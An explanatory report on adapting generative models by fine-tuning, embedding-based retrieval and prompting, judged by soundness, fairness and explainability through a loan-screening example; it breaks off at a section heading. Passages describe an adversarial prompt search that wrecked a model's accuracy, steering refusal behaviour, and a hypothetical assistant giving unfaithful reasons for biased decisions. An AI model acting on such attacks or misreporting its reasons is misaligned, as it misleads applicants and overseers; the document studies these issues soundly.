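# Fine-tuning, embedding and prompting: how far each makes generative model outputs sound, fair and explainable

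## What are fine-tuning, embedding and prompting, and what would it mean for them to work?

Fine-tuning, embedding and prompting are methods for adapting a generative model that someone else has trained. A generative model produces new text, images or sound from patterns in its training data. The best-known kind, the large language model behind a chatbot, generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Few organisations can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most take one from a developer and adapt it. They can train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), use numerical representations of text to find documents for it or to alter its inner workings (embedding), or write better instructions for it (prompting).

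Banks already work this way. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* describes 15 projects that ten banks tried out under its supervision. It lists three ways to improve a model: prompt engineering, document retrieval and a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute.

Suppose a lender adopts a ready-made language model to screen loan applications. For each application, the model returns a recommendation (approve, decline, or refer to a human) with a short reason. The lender wants the recommendations to be right and to treat applicants alike, and it wants the stated reasons to be the real ones. An employer could use the same kind of assistant to screen job applications.

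### Where each lever acts

Write the model as a probability distribution $p(y \mid x, c; \theta)$. Here $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the question (the loan application), and $c$ is the context, meaning everything else in the input: instructions, examples, documents. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training has set, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Because the model writes token by token, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

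$$p(y \mid x, c; \theta) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. At each step the software usually draws the next token at random from the likely candidates. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, point out the consequence: the output may vary even when the input does not. One good answer from the loan assistant therefore proves little, and any serious measurement needs repeated runs.

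Fine-tuning changes $\theta$. Prompting and retrieval both change $c$. In prompting, a person does this by hand, while in retrieval a program picks documents to suit each $x$. Editing the model's internal representations changes the computation between input and output but leaves $x$, $c$ and $\theta$ the same.

New weights affect every later request, while a prompt affects only the requests that include it, and the lender can rewrite it in a minute. Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, but editing its internal representations requires running the model on hardware one controls or finding a provider that offers the service.

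### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of an input and a desired answer: past applications, say, with the recommendation an experienced underwriter wrote for each. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the objective in its standard form:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Training goes through each desired answer one token at a time and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the answer's next token. The formula has no term for truth or fairness, so if the underwriter made a mistake or held a prejudice, training pushes the model to reproduce it.

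Developers keep some examples back to test whether the model has learned anything general. The banks in the HKMA trials typically trained on 70 to 80% of their data, used another 10 to 20% to choose between versions of the model, and used the rest only for the final test.

Preference training is a variant of fine-tuning in which each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. Training adjusts the model's weights towards producing the better answer.

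Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each new task leaves the organisation with another complete copy of the model to store. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of Hu and colleagues, avoids this. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer picks a small rank $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

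For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an ordinary size, full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, about 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The restriction lowers quality slightly, though Hu and colleagues reported results on a par with full fine-tuning or better. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more systematically, on nine models and four customers' datasets at the AI company Baseten. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of its improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters. The comparisons measured how much probability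 the model gave to held-out target answers, which is a narrower test than whether a customer would find the answers good.

### Embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. An embedding model computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, then combines these into one vector for the whole passage, often by averaging. The aim, according to Baidya's *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), is to place texts with similar meanings close together and texts with different meanings far apart.

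The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the question "Does part-time income count?" has the embedding (2, 1, 2), a passage on the lender's income rules has (1, 2, 2), and a notice of branch opening hours has (2, −2, −1). Each vector has length 3, so the question's similarity to the income rules is (2 + 2 + 4) / (3 × 3) = 0.89, and its similarity to the opening hours is (4 − 2 − 2) / (3 × 3) = 0. A retrieval system would therefore give the model the income rules.

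*Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of generative AI and hiring, uses the same number, cosine similarity, to measure how closely workers' proposals match job posts.

Which texts get similar embeddings depends on how the embedding model was trained. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) showed that sentence vectors taken directly from BERT, an influential language model of the time, worked poorly for cosine comparison and did worse than averages of older word vectors. Further training for this purpose fixed the problem. Baidya adds that a model trained to match paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because questions and answers use such different words.

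Closeness is also a poor measure of agreement. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), texts that express opposite sentiments about one subject typically get cosine similarities within 0.05 to 0.10 of each other. So "part-time income counts in full" and "part-time income never counts" may score almost equally well against the applicant's question. The lender can use the score to judge whether a passage is on the right subject, but not whether it is true or current.

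The word "embedding" also covers a second use of vectors. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes vectors of its own, the internal representations or activations. Developers can edit them as the model runs, a technique that goes by the name of activation steering. In the simplest version, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, one adds a fixed vector $v$ to the representation $h$:

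$$h' = h + \beta v$$

with $\beta$ controlling the strength. (The literature often writes $\alpha$ here too; it has no connection with the $\alpha$ of LoRA.)

A common way to find a useful $v$ is to run the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set's average from the other's. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes this method and gives a simplified account of the output, in which the probability of a continuation $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the model's representation of the input and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector associated with $y$.

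On that account one can work out what an edit does. Adding $\beta v$ to $\lambda(x)$ multiplies the odds of "approve" against "decline" by

$$\exp\big(\beta\, v^{\top}(\gamma(\text{approve}) - \gamma(\text{decline}))\big)$$

If the exponent is 1, even odds become 2.7 to 1, and the chance of approval (with only those two outcomes) rises from 50% to 73%. This calculation is simplified, because developers mostly intervene at a middle layer and all the later layers then transform the change. *Belief Dynamics* states that nobody knows precisely why steering works.

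Steering reliably changes some behaviours, including refusal, helpfulness and style, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering also usually needs less data than fine-tuning and can be combined with prompting. If some direction in the activations encodes an applicant's ethnicity, the lender might hope to use steering to remove that direction.

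### Prompting

A prompt is everything the developer or user writes into the model's input. The simplest kind, a zero-shot prompt, gives the task without solved examples: "Assess this application against the policy below and answer approve, decline or refer." A few-shot prompt adds a few applications with the correct recommendations. The model picks up the pattern from $c$ but its weights don't change, so the effect ends when the examples are removed from the input. This is the main difference from fine-tuning, which may use the same examples.

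A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers: first the income, then the debts, then the comparison with the policy, then the recommendation. Many recent models do this unasked, because their developers trained them to. Call the written reasoning $z$ and the final answer $a$. Then

$$p(a \mid x, c; \theta) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, c; \theta)\; p(a \mid x, c, z; \theta)$$

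The benefit can come from the second factor. Once the model has written down that repayments take up 31% of income, it can use that figure in everything it computes afterwards, and it no longer has to get from the raw application to a verdict in one step. But the formula doesn't specify how much $a$ depends on $z$. The model could reach the same verdict whatever the reasoning contained, so a chain of thought is evidence about the cause of an answer only after somebody has tested whether the answer depends on it.

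### What "working" means

Financial supervisors want much the same things from such systems as the lender does. In *Humans keeping AI in check*, Prenio and Yong (2021) reviewed policy documents from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions, along with cross-industry guidance, and found five recurring principles: reliability or soundness, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) repeated the review in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* and found that ethics had become less explicit, while explainability now appeared as a separate theme, along with security, safety and data privacy.

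Both surveys come from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel-based bank for central banks. On its page for the later paper, the BIS attributes the views to the authors, not to itself or its members. The list is therefore a summary of what many supervisors ask for, not a BIS standard.

**Soundness** means that an output is correct, that its evidence supports it, and that the model withholds it when it does not know. The last part has its place in official thinking too: one of the principles of explainable AI that Crisanto and colleagues take from the US standards body NIST is that a system should operate only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. Two simple measures go together:

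- the share of supported claims, which is the number of claims with support in the evidence divided by the number of claims made;
- the abstention rate, which is the number of questions the model declines to answer divided by the number it receives.

The share of claims that are supported and the share of questions declined are each misleading alone. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions, declines 20, and makes 400 claims in its other answers, 380 of them supported. It then scores 95% for support and 20% for declining. A second assistant answers all 100 questions and makes 500 claims, 425 of them supported, so it scores 85% and 0%. It has made 45 more supported claims than the first, and 55 more unsupported ones. Which assistant is better depends on how much harm an unsupported claim does, and on whether the first assistant would have got the 20 declined questions wrong.

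An answer is grounded if it agrees with the passages the model received. A grounded answer can still be false, for example if those passages come from last year's lending policy and the policy has since changed.

**Fairness** means treating people alike where one should, and it has several measures because people disagree about what that requires. The counterfactual gap compares two versions of one application that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the name:

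$$\Delta = p(\text{approve} \mid x_{A}) - p(\text{approve} \mid x_{B})$$

Parity between groups compares approval rates among the actual applicants. Skew in representation applies where the model generates people, and measures how far their makeup differs from a chosen reference. If 80 of 100 generated pictures of a loan officer show men and the reference is one half, the skew is 30 percentage points. Choosing the reference is partly a moral decision.

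These measures can conflict. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants in group A meet the income rule, and 50 of 100 in group B do. An assistant that applies the rule exactly has a counterfactual gap of zero and a parity gap of 20 points. It could close the parity gap only by creating a counterfactual gap or by changing the rule.

The wording of the test prompts also affects how fair a model appears. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, with several paraphrases and repeated runs. They set a 5% threshold for the rate of stereotyped keywords. All four groups exceeded it when the prompt asked the model to continue a story, and none did when it asked for a personnel memo. Prompts for a description of a job applicant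 gave results in between. A fairness score therefore means little without the prompts used to produce it. They also warn against discarding refusals as missing data, since a model that refuses one group's requests more often is treating people unequally.

**Explainability** means that people can learn why the model produced its output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues illustrate it with almost the same question as the lender's, asking why a model recommended accepting a credit application. They use "interpretability" to mean an understanding of the model's inner workings, though they acknowledge that NIST uses the two terms the other way round. Crisanto and colleagues note that consumer protection rules generally require lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision.

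An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Reader ratings measure only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input. If the assistant gives low income as its reason for declining, one can raise only the income in the file and run it again to see whether the decision changes. The share of explanations that pass this test is a rough measure of faithfulness, because a decision can have several causes at once. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among the known limits of explanation techniques that explanations may misrepresent the model's actual decision and that misleading ones can appear plausible.

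### One property without the others

An output can be sound, fair or explainable without being either of the other two. For example, the lender's policy might require an income of £30,000 and allow staff either to approve or to refer anyone with less than a year in their job.

Two applicants, Emily and Aisha, differ only in their names. Both earn £34,000 and started work eight months ago. The assistant approves Emily and refers Aisha, "because she has been in her job for less than a year". Every claim is true and the policy permits both recommendations, so each answer is sound. But a test shows that changing Aisha's name to Emily would have changed her result, so the treatment is unfair. The test also shows that a longer employment record would not have changed it, so the stated reason is unfaithful.

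Suppose the assistant treats monthly income as annual income. It puts everyone's income at about £3,000 a year and declines them all, citing a thin credit history. Swapping the names makes no difference, and every group has an approval rate of zero. The assistant is fair by those measures, but its recommendations are wrong and the reasons it gives have nothing to do with the error.

In a third version, the assistant declines an applicant and gives the postcode as the reason. A rerun with a different postcode produces an approval, so the explanation is faithful and the applicant knows what to challenge. The recommendation is unsound because the policy contains no rule about postcodes, and unfair because the postcode belongs to a district where most residents come from one ethnic minority.

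## Does prompting make answers more accurate?

A prompt can bring out an ability the model already has, as in "compare the applicant's income with the policy minimum", or supply a fact the model lacks, as in "the policy minimum is £30,000". To supply a fact, the person writing the prompt has to know it.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) illustrate how much a prompt's effect depends on earlier training. They told models to act as a "Safety Monitor" and then sent them harmful requests. Among models that had learned to refuse such requests, the role raised refusals on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Two other models had lost this tendency during further training on reasoning problems, which included no safety examples, and they refused 0% of the requests with or without the role.

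### Instructions and worked examples

Telling a model what format its answer should take can make it more consistent on questions it can already answer, without helping it solve new ones. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 100 times under each prompt. Removing the sentence that prescribed an answer format lowered the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share that each model answered correctly in most runs barely changed.

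Neither of those models reasons at length before answering, as many newer ones do. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tried three prompts on eight reasoning models, using 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The first prompt just asked for the answer, the second assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third allowed only a single letter in reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively. Scores that high leave little room to improve, but this can't fully explain why the prompts made so little difference, because a small model that got 56.7% with the first prompt got only 57.9% with the second.

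More instruction can lower accuracy. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, compared a one-line prompt with a carefully engineered one on two recent open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the engineered prompt lowered the score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 2.1 and 2.4 points. On competition mathematics it added 2.0 and 4.0 points, though the 2.0-point gain could easily be chance. They attribute the HotpotQA result to the models already giving short answers from the passages without being told to.

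Examples in a prompt can make answers less accurate if models copy their format as well as the task. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) showed 29 open models five school mathematics problems with only the final answers, then asked a sixth. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower on average than without the examples. The models had copied the short format, writing long answers, often with working, to 4.0% of problems with the examples and 43.7% without them. When Ariel and colleagues left no room for working in either condition, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so the examples were useful in themselves but did more harm by suppressing reasoning.

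### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

The original chain-of-thought prompts avoided this problem because their examples included the reasoning steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the generic sentence "Let's think step by step" was later found to improve results on many benchmarks without any examples, though often by less than a prompt written for the task.

Prompting can make answers much more accurate on some tasks. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but gave no consistent gain on three other benchmarks. This fits how chain-of-thought prompting works, since writing down intermediate results helps when the task has them.

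Whether newer models gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on the baseline. The usual baseline is a prompt that asks for only the final answer, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. Ariel and colleagues therefore added a stricter baseline, in which they wrote the start of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on 398 competition problems with its built-in reasoning mode off. When asked for only the answer, it still wrote long replies to 79% of the problems. Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting was 2.7 points higher than with the usual baseline and 16.0 points higher than with the stricter one.

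Reasoning adds up to 16 points to this model's score, but asking for it adds less than 3, because the model reasons without being asked. The 16 points may overstate the effect of reasoning, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb the answer in other ways, as Ariel and colleagues acknowledge. When Ku switched off the reasoning phase in two models, GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4%. Almost all of Claude's loss was on logical reasoning, and almost none was on reading comprehension.

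*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) goes further and suggests that step-by-step instructions may conflict with the way a reasoning-trained model tends to solve a problem. The lender can easily test such an instruction but can no longer assume it will help. It matters more whether the model has enough room to reason before it answers "approve" or "decline".

### Expert roles

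A role such as "you are an experienced underwriter" contains no facts about underwriting. The persona experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that it can make a model worse at using facts it already has. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, even the shortest expert role lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long description lowered it to 66.3%. One small model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but when given a mathematician's role, it added 3 and 6 and answered that there were nine outcomes.

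Roles did raise scores for writing and for extracting information, where the model grading the answers gave higher scores for format and tone. They may be more useful for writing the lender's letter to a refused applicant than for making the decision. Roles may not harm the strongest models, since Ku's expert role made no measurable overall difference to them.

### Checking, voting and abstaining

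When a model checks its own answer, it uses the same weights that produced the answer, so an assistant that misread the policy once may misread it again. A check is more likely to work when it adds new information. Ku fine-tuned a small model on 209 official explanations of test questions so that it could score reasoning, then used it to pick the best of five answers from the original model. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.6%, though on only 77 questions.

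The wording of a prompt also affects how readily a model flags errors. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that verify citations, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 87% of the faulty citations with the default prompt but also flagged 47% of the sound ones. An automatically improved prompt reduced false alarms to 22% and detection to 75%. The new prompt was better overall, since the average of the accuracy rates for faulty and sound citations rose from 70% to 76%. However, a lender that worries mainly about missed errors might prefer the original.

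Another approach is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose the model answers a particular question correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The chance that at least three of five attempts are correct is

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.7$ this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. For $p = 0.4$ it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to about 32%. Voting reduces random error, where the model usually gets the question right but occasionally misses, but it reinforces systematic error, because when the model is usually wrong, the vote usually is too. On a test made up half of each kind of question, average accuracy would rise from 55% to 58%, which would obscure the drop in accuracy on half the questions.

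Ku's results with five samples follow this pattern. Voting raised one small model's accuracy from 58.7% to 62.6%, correcting 98 answers but making 58 correct ones wrong. GPT-5 went from 97.3% to 99.0%. Ku calls such gains negligible, which seems harsh when voting fixed 18 of GPT-5's 28 errors and introduced none. But voting can't correct the other ten, and Ku reports that when leading models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times.

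The lender could also tell the assistant to answer "refer" whenever it is unsure, but that makes the remaining answers more accurate only if the assistant tends to be unsure about the applications it would get wrong. Suppose it would get 70 of 100 applications right. If it refers 20 at random, it gets about 56 of the other 80 right, which is still 70%. If 15 of the 20 are ones it would have got wrong, it gets 65 of 80 right, or 81%. The instruction also has to work against training that rewards guessing. The lender cannot rely on disagreement between repeated runs to reveal errors either, because a systematic error recurs in every run.

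### How much does the wording matter?

The format of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time. Larger models, more examples and instruction training did not eliminate this sensitivity. A format that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another.

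Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It compared rigid scoring, such as reading the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. On one science exam, Gemma 2, a small Google model, scored between 25% and 90% under the rigid method depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The model had been giving right answers in forms that the scoring software did not recognise.

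*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement between model judges' verdicts when the judging prompt was reworded. But when Hua and colleagues had human annotators check a sample of answers, the annotators largely agreed with the model judge. The check also found variation that the artefact argument does not explain. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of the hardest science questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others.

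Changing a prompt's wording affects average results much less than early work suggested, but it can still change individual answers. Meincke and colleagues found no difference in GPT-4o's overall results between "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". But over 100 runs per question, the polite version did 61 points better on one question and 63 points worse on another. These were the extremes among 198 questions, though gaps that large over so many runs are not luck. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found the same pattern in four fine-tuned models, where on average 54% of the variability came from the interaction between the phrasing and the particular example. There may be no best wording. If a model assesses loan applications, an applicant's result could depend on the prompt's wording even when the average over thousands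 of applications holds steady.

Sensitivity persists in some newer models and tasks:

- *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of the instructions reproduced 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the original labels. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to protect first in an emergency and found no reliable shift in the choices of four models.
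- *AlienBench* (2026) scored the novelty of imagined creatures under six similar wordings. GPT-6 Astra's mean score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57.

Ku's near-identical scores came from questions with one right answer and models that reason before answering. Prompt wording seems to matter more when the task doesn't specify the standard for judging an answer, as when a lending policy is vague.

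### Automatic prompt search

A model can rewrite a prompt on request, but according to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) it can't tell which version will work best. Automatic prompt search therefore tests candidates on examples with known answers. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, works like this:

1. It runs the current prompt on a few training examples and records the model's reasoning and output, together with written feedback from the scorer.
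2. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
3. If the revision beats its parent on those examples, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that do best on at least one validation example, favouring prompts that lead on many. This stops the search from polishing one early success for ever.
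5. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best validation average.

Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of a small open model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.2 to 54.9 and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights rather than its prompts, raised Qwen3 8B's score only to 48.9 and used about six times as many runs of the system as GEPA on average.

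Giummarra and colleagues later tested GEPA independently. On competition mathematics, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. The winning DeepSeek prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular way. These are the answer key's conventions, so part of what the search found was the expected answer format. That is useful if the lender's underwriters have similar unwritten conventions.

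Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA improved neither model on HotpotQA, although Agrawal and colleagues had reported gains of 20 and 31 points there. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the system had to search for its documents, and the evolved prompt included instructions for writing a better second search query. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the passages along with the question, which left less to improve.

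They also explain why a prompt can win in development and fail in use. If a search tries $k$ candidates that are no better than the original on $n$ examples, the luckiest will still appear to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the score differences between the new prompt and the old. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with $n = 100$, $k = 9$ and $\sigma_\Delta = 0.181$, that comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's best candidate had gained 1.3 points in validation, and it lost 0.8 on fresh questions. The formula is only a rough guide, because successive candidates resemble each other. But the danger is real: SkillOpt, a newer method that edits a document of task advice, gained 15.6 points in validation with Qwen and then lost 3.2 on the test.

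Prompt optimisers such as GEPA do worse with small datasets. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had 30 training examples, and its prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the unoptimised prompt. Optimisers also have less room to improve a prompt that is already good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to an already engineered prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools, and gained 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures.

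Evidence on whether prompts transfer between models is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues transferred prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini and kept a gain of 9 points. However, *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3.2 did not reliably help other models, and handwritten prompts sometimes did better. A lender that changes its model should expect to retest its prompts. Human editing may still be worthwhile, since *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, got its best result by combining automatic search with human revision.

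### What a prompt cannot do

An instruction makes some outputs more likely, but nothing in the model enforces it. Ariel and colleagues told their 29 models "Do not show any working under any circumstances", but they still answered at length a third of the time. A model can also take an instruction too literally. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmful prompts. A few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. The lender can guard against such failures with ordinary software that accepts only "approve", "decline" or "refer" and sends anything else to a person. The format will then be valid, but the recommendation may still be wrong.

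Rewording a prompt also cannot extract a fact that the model never learned. If the lender raised its minimum income last week, a model trained last year will not have the new figure, even if the prompt gives it an expert role or asks it to reason carefully, and five samples may agree on the old figure. Someone can paste the new rule into the prompt, but with thousands of pages of policy, the lender also needs a way to find the right passage for each application.

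## Does retrieval by embedding make answers more accurate?

Retrieval helps when a question depends on a fact the model lacks, such as last week's change to the lender's minimum income. A search program finds the relevant passage and adds it to the prompt, so nobody has to predict which rule an application will involve. The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the passage or the model misuses it.

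### From question to answer

A typical system works like this:

1. A program splits the lender's documents into pieces of a few paragraphs each.
2. An embedding model turns each piece into a vector, and the program stores the vectors in an index.
3. When a question arrives, an embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. The program ranks the pieces by their similarity to the question and keeps, say, the best 50.
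5. A slower model, the reranker, reads the question together with each of the 50 and puts them in a better order.
6. The program pastes the top five into the prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

The first two steps happen once, before any query. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* that the same index then serves every later query, which makes searching a large collection fast. However, one vector has to represent everything someone might later ask about a passage. Splitting can also cause problems. If the rule on part-time income ends up in one piece and its exception in the next, a search may return only the rule.

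Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the right passage reaches the model, $u$ the share of those that the model answers correctly, and $m$ the share it answers correctly when the passage is missing. Total accuracy is then

$$A = r\,u + (1-r)\,m$$

If retrieval finds the needed passage for 85% of questions ($r = 0.85$), and the model answers correctly 92% of the time with the passage ($u = 0.92$) and 20% of the time without it ($m = 0.20$), overall accuracy is 0.782 + 0.030 = 0.812, or 81.2%. If the model would also get 20% right without retrieval, then retrieval adds 61.2 percentage points. Of the 18.8 errors left in every 100 questions, 12 come from missing passages and 6.8 from passages that the model had but used badly.

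Changing one term can also change the other. Suppose the lender passes 20 pieces to the model instead of five, which raises $r$ to 0.93, but the extra text interferes with the model's answers and lowers $u$ to 0.84. Accuracy falls to 79.5%, even though the search scores better when measured alone. The lender therefore needs to measure both terms, which means recording what the search returned for each test question.

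### Can one vector per document support every search?

The usual measure of a search is recall, the share of relevant documents it returns. Recall at 10 counts only the first ten results. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether the length of the vectors limits recall.

Give each of $n$ documents a vector $v_i$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. A set $S$ of $k$ documents is retrievable with margin $\gamma$ if some query vector $u_S$, also of length 1, scores every document in the set at least $2\gamma$ above every document outside it:

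$$\min_{i \in S} u_S \cdot v_i \;\ge\; \max_{j \notin S} u_S \cdot v_j + 2\gamma$$

The margin matters because real vectors are noisy, and a tiny gap would vanish with a small change of wording or a rounding error. Weller and colleagues proved that if every possible set of $k$ documents is retrievable with margin $\gamma$, then

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Take two different sets $S$ and $T$, with a document $i$ that is only in $S$ and a document $j$ that is only in $T$. The query for $S$ scores $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and the query for $T$ does the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives

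$$(u_S - u_T) \cdot (v_i - v_j) \ge 4\gamma$$

Since $v_i - v_j$ has length at most 2, $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the larger ball can hold at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ of the smaller ones. There is one small ball for each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ sets, so taking logarithms gives the bound.

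For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs of documents, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. Weller and colleagues note that most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research embeddings have about 4,096. On these figures, embedding size is unlikely to be a problem for the lender, because a question about one application seldom needs more than a few passages.

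The lower bound of 425 dimensions for sets of 100 is also less alarming than it looks, because it assumes a margin that is impossible in any dimension. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, attribute poor retrieval mainly to the difficulty of learning good vectors. In the later conference version, Wang and colleagues show that in a large collection the gap in scores cannot exceed about $1/\sqrt{k}$, regardless of the number of dimensions. For $k = 100$ the limit is about 0.1, but a margin of 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. With the largest possible margin, about 0.05, the theorem behind the 425 figure requires at least 335 dimensions.

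Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that to get a margin close to the best possible, it is necessary and sufficient for the number of dimensions to grow in proportion to $k \log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of documents and $k$ is the number in each set. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises this quantity by only 60%, which explains why short vectors can serve huge collections. The result doesn't give a usable constant, so the lender can't use it to work out exactly how many dimensions it needs.

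### The free-embedding experiment and LIMIT

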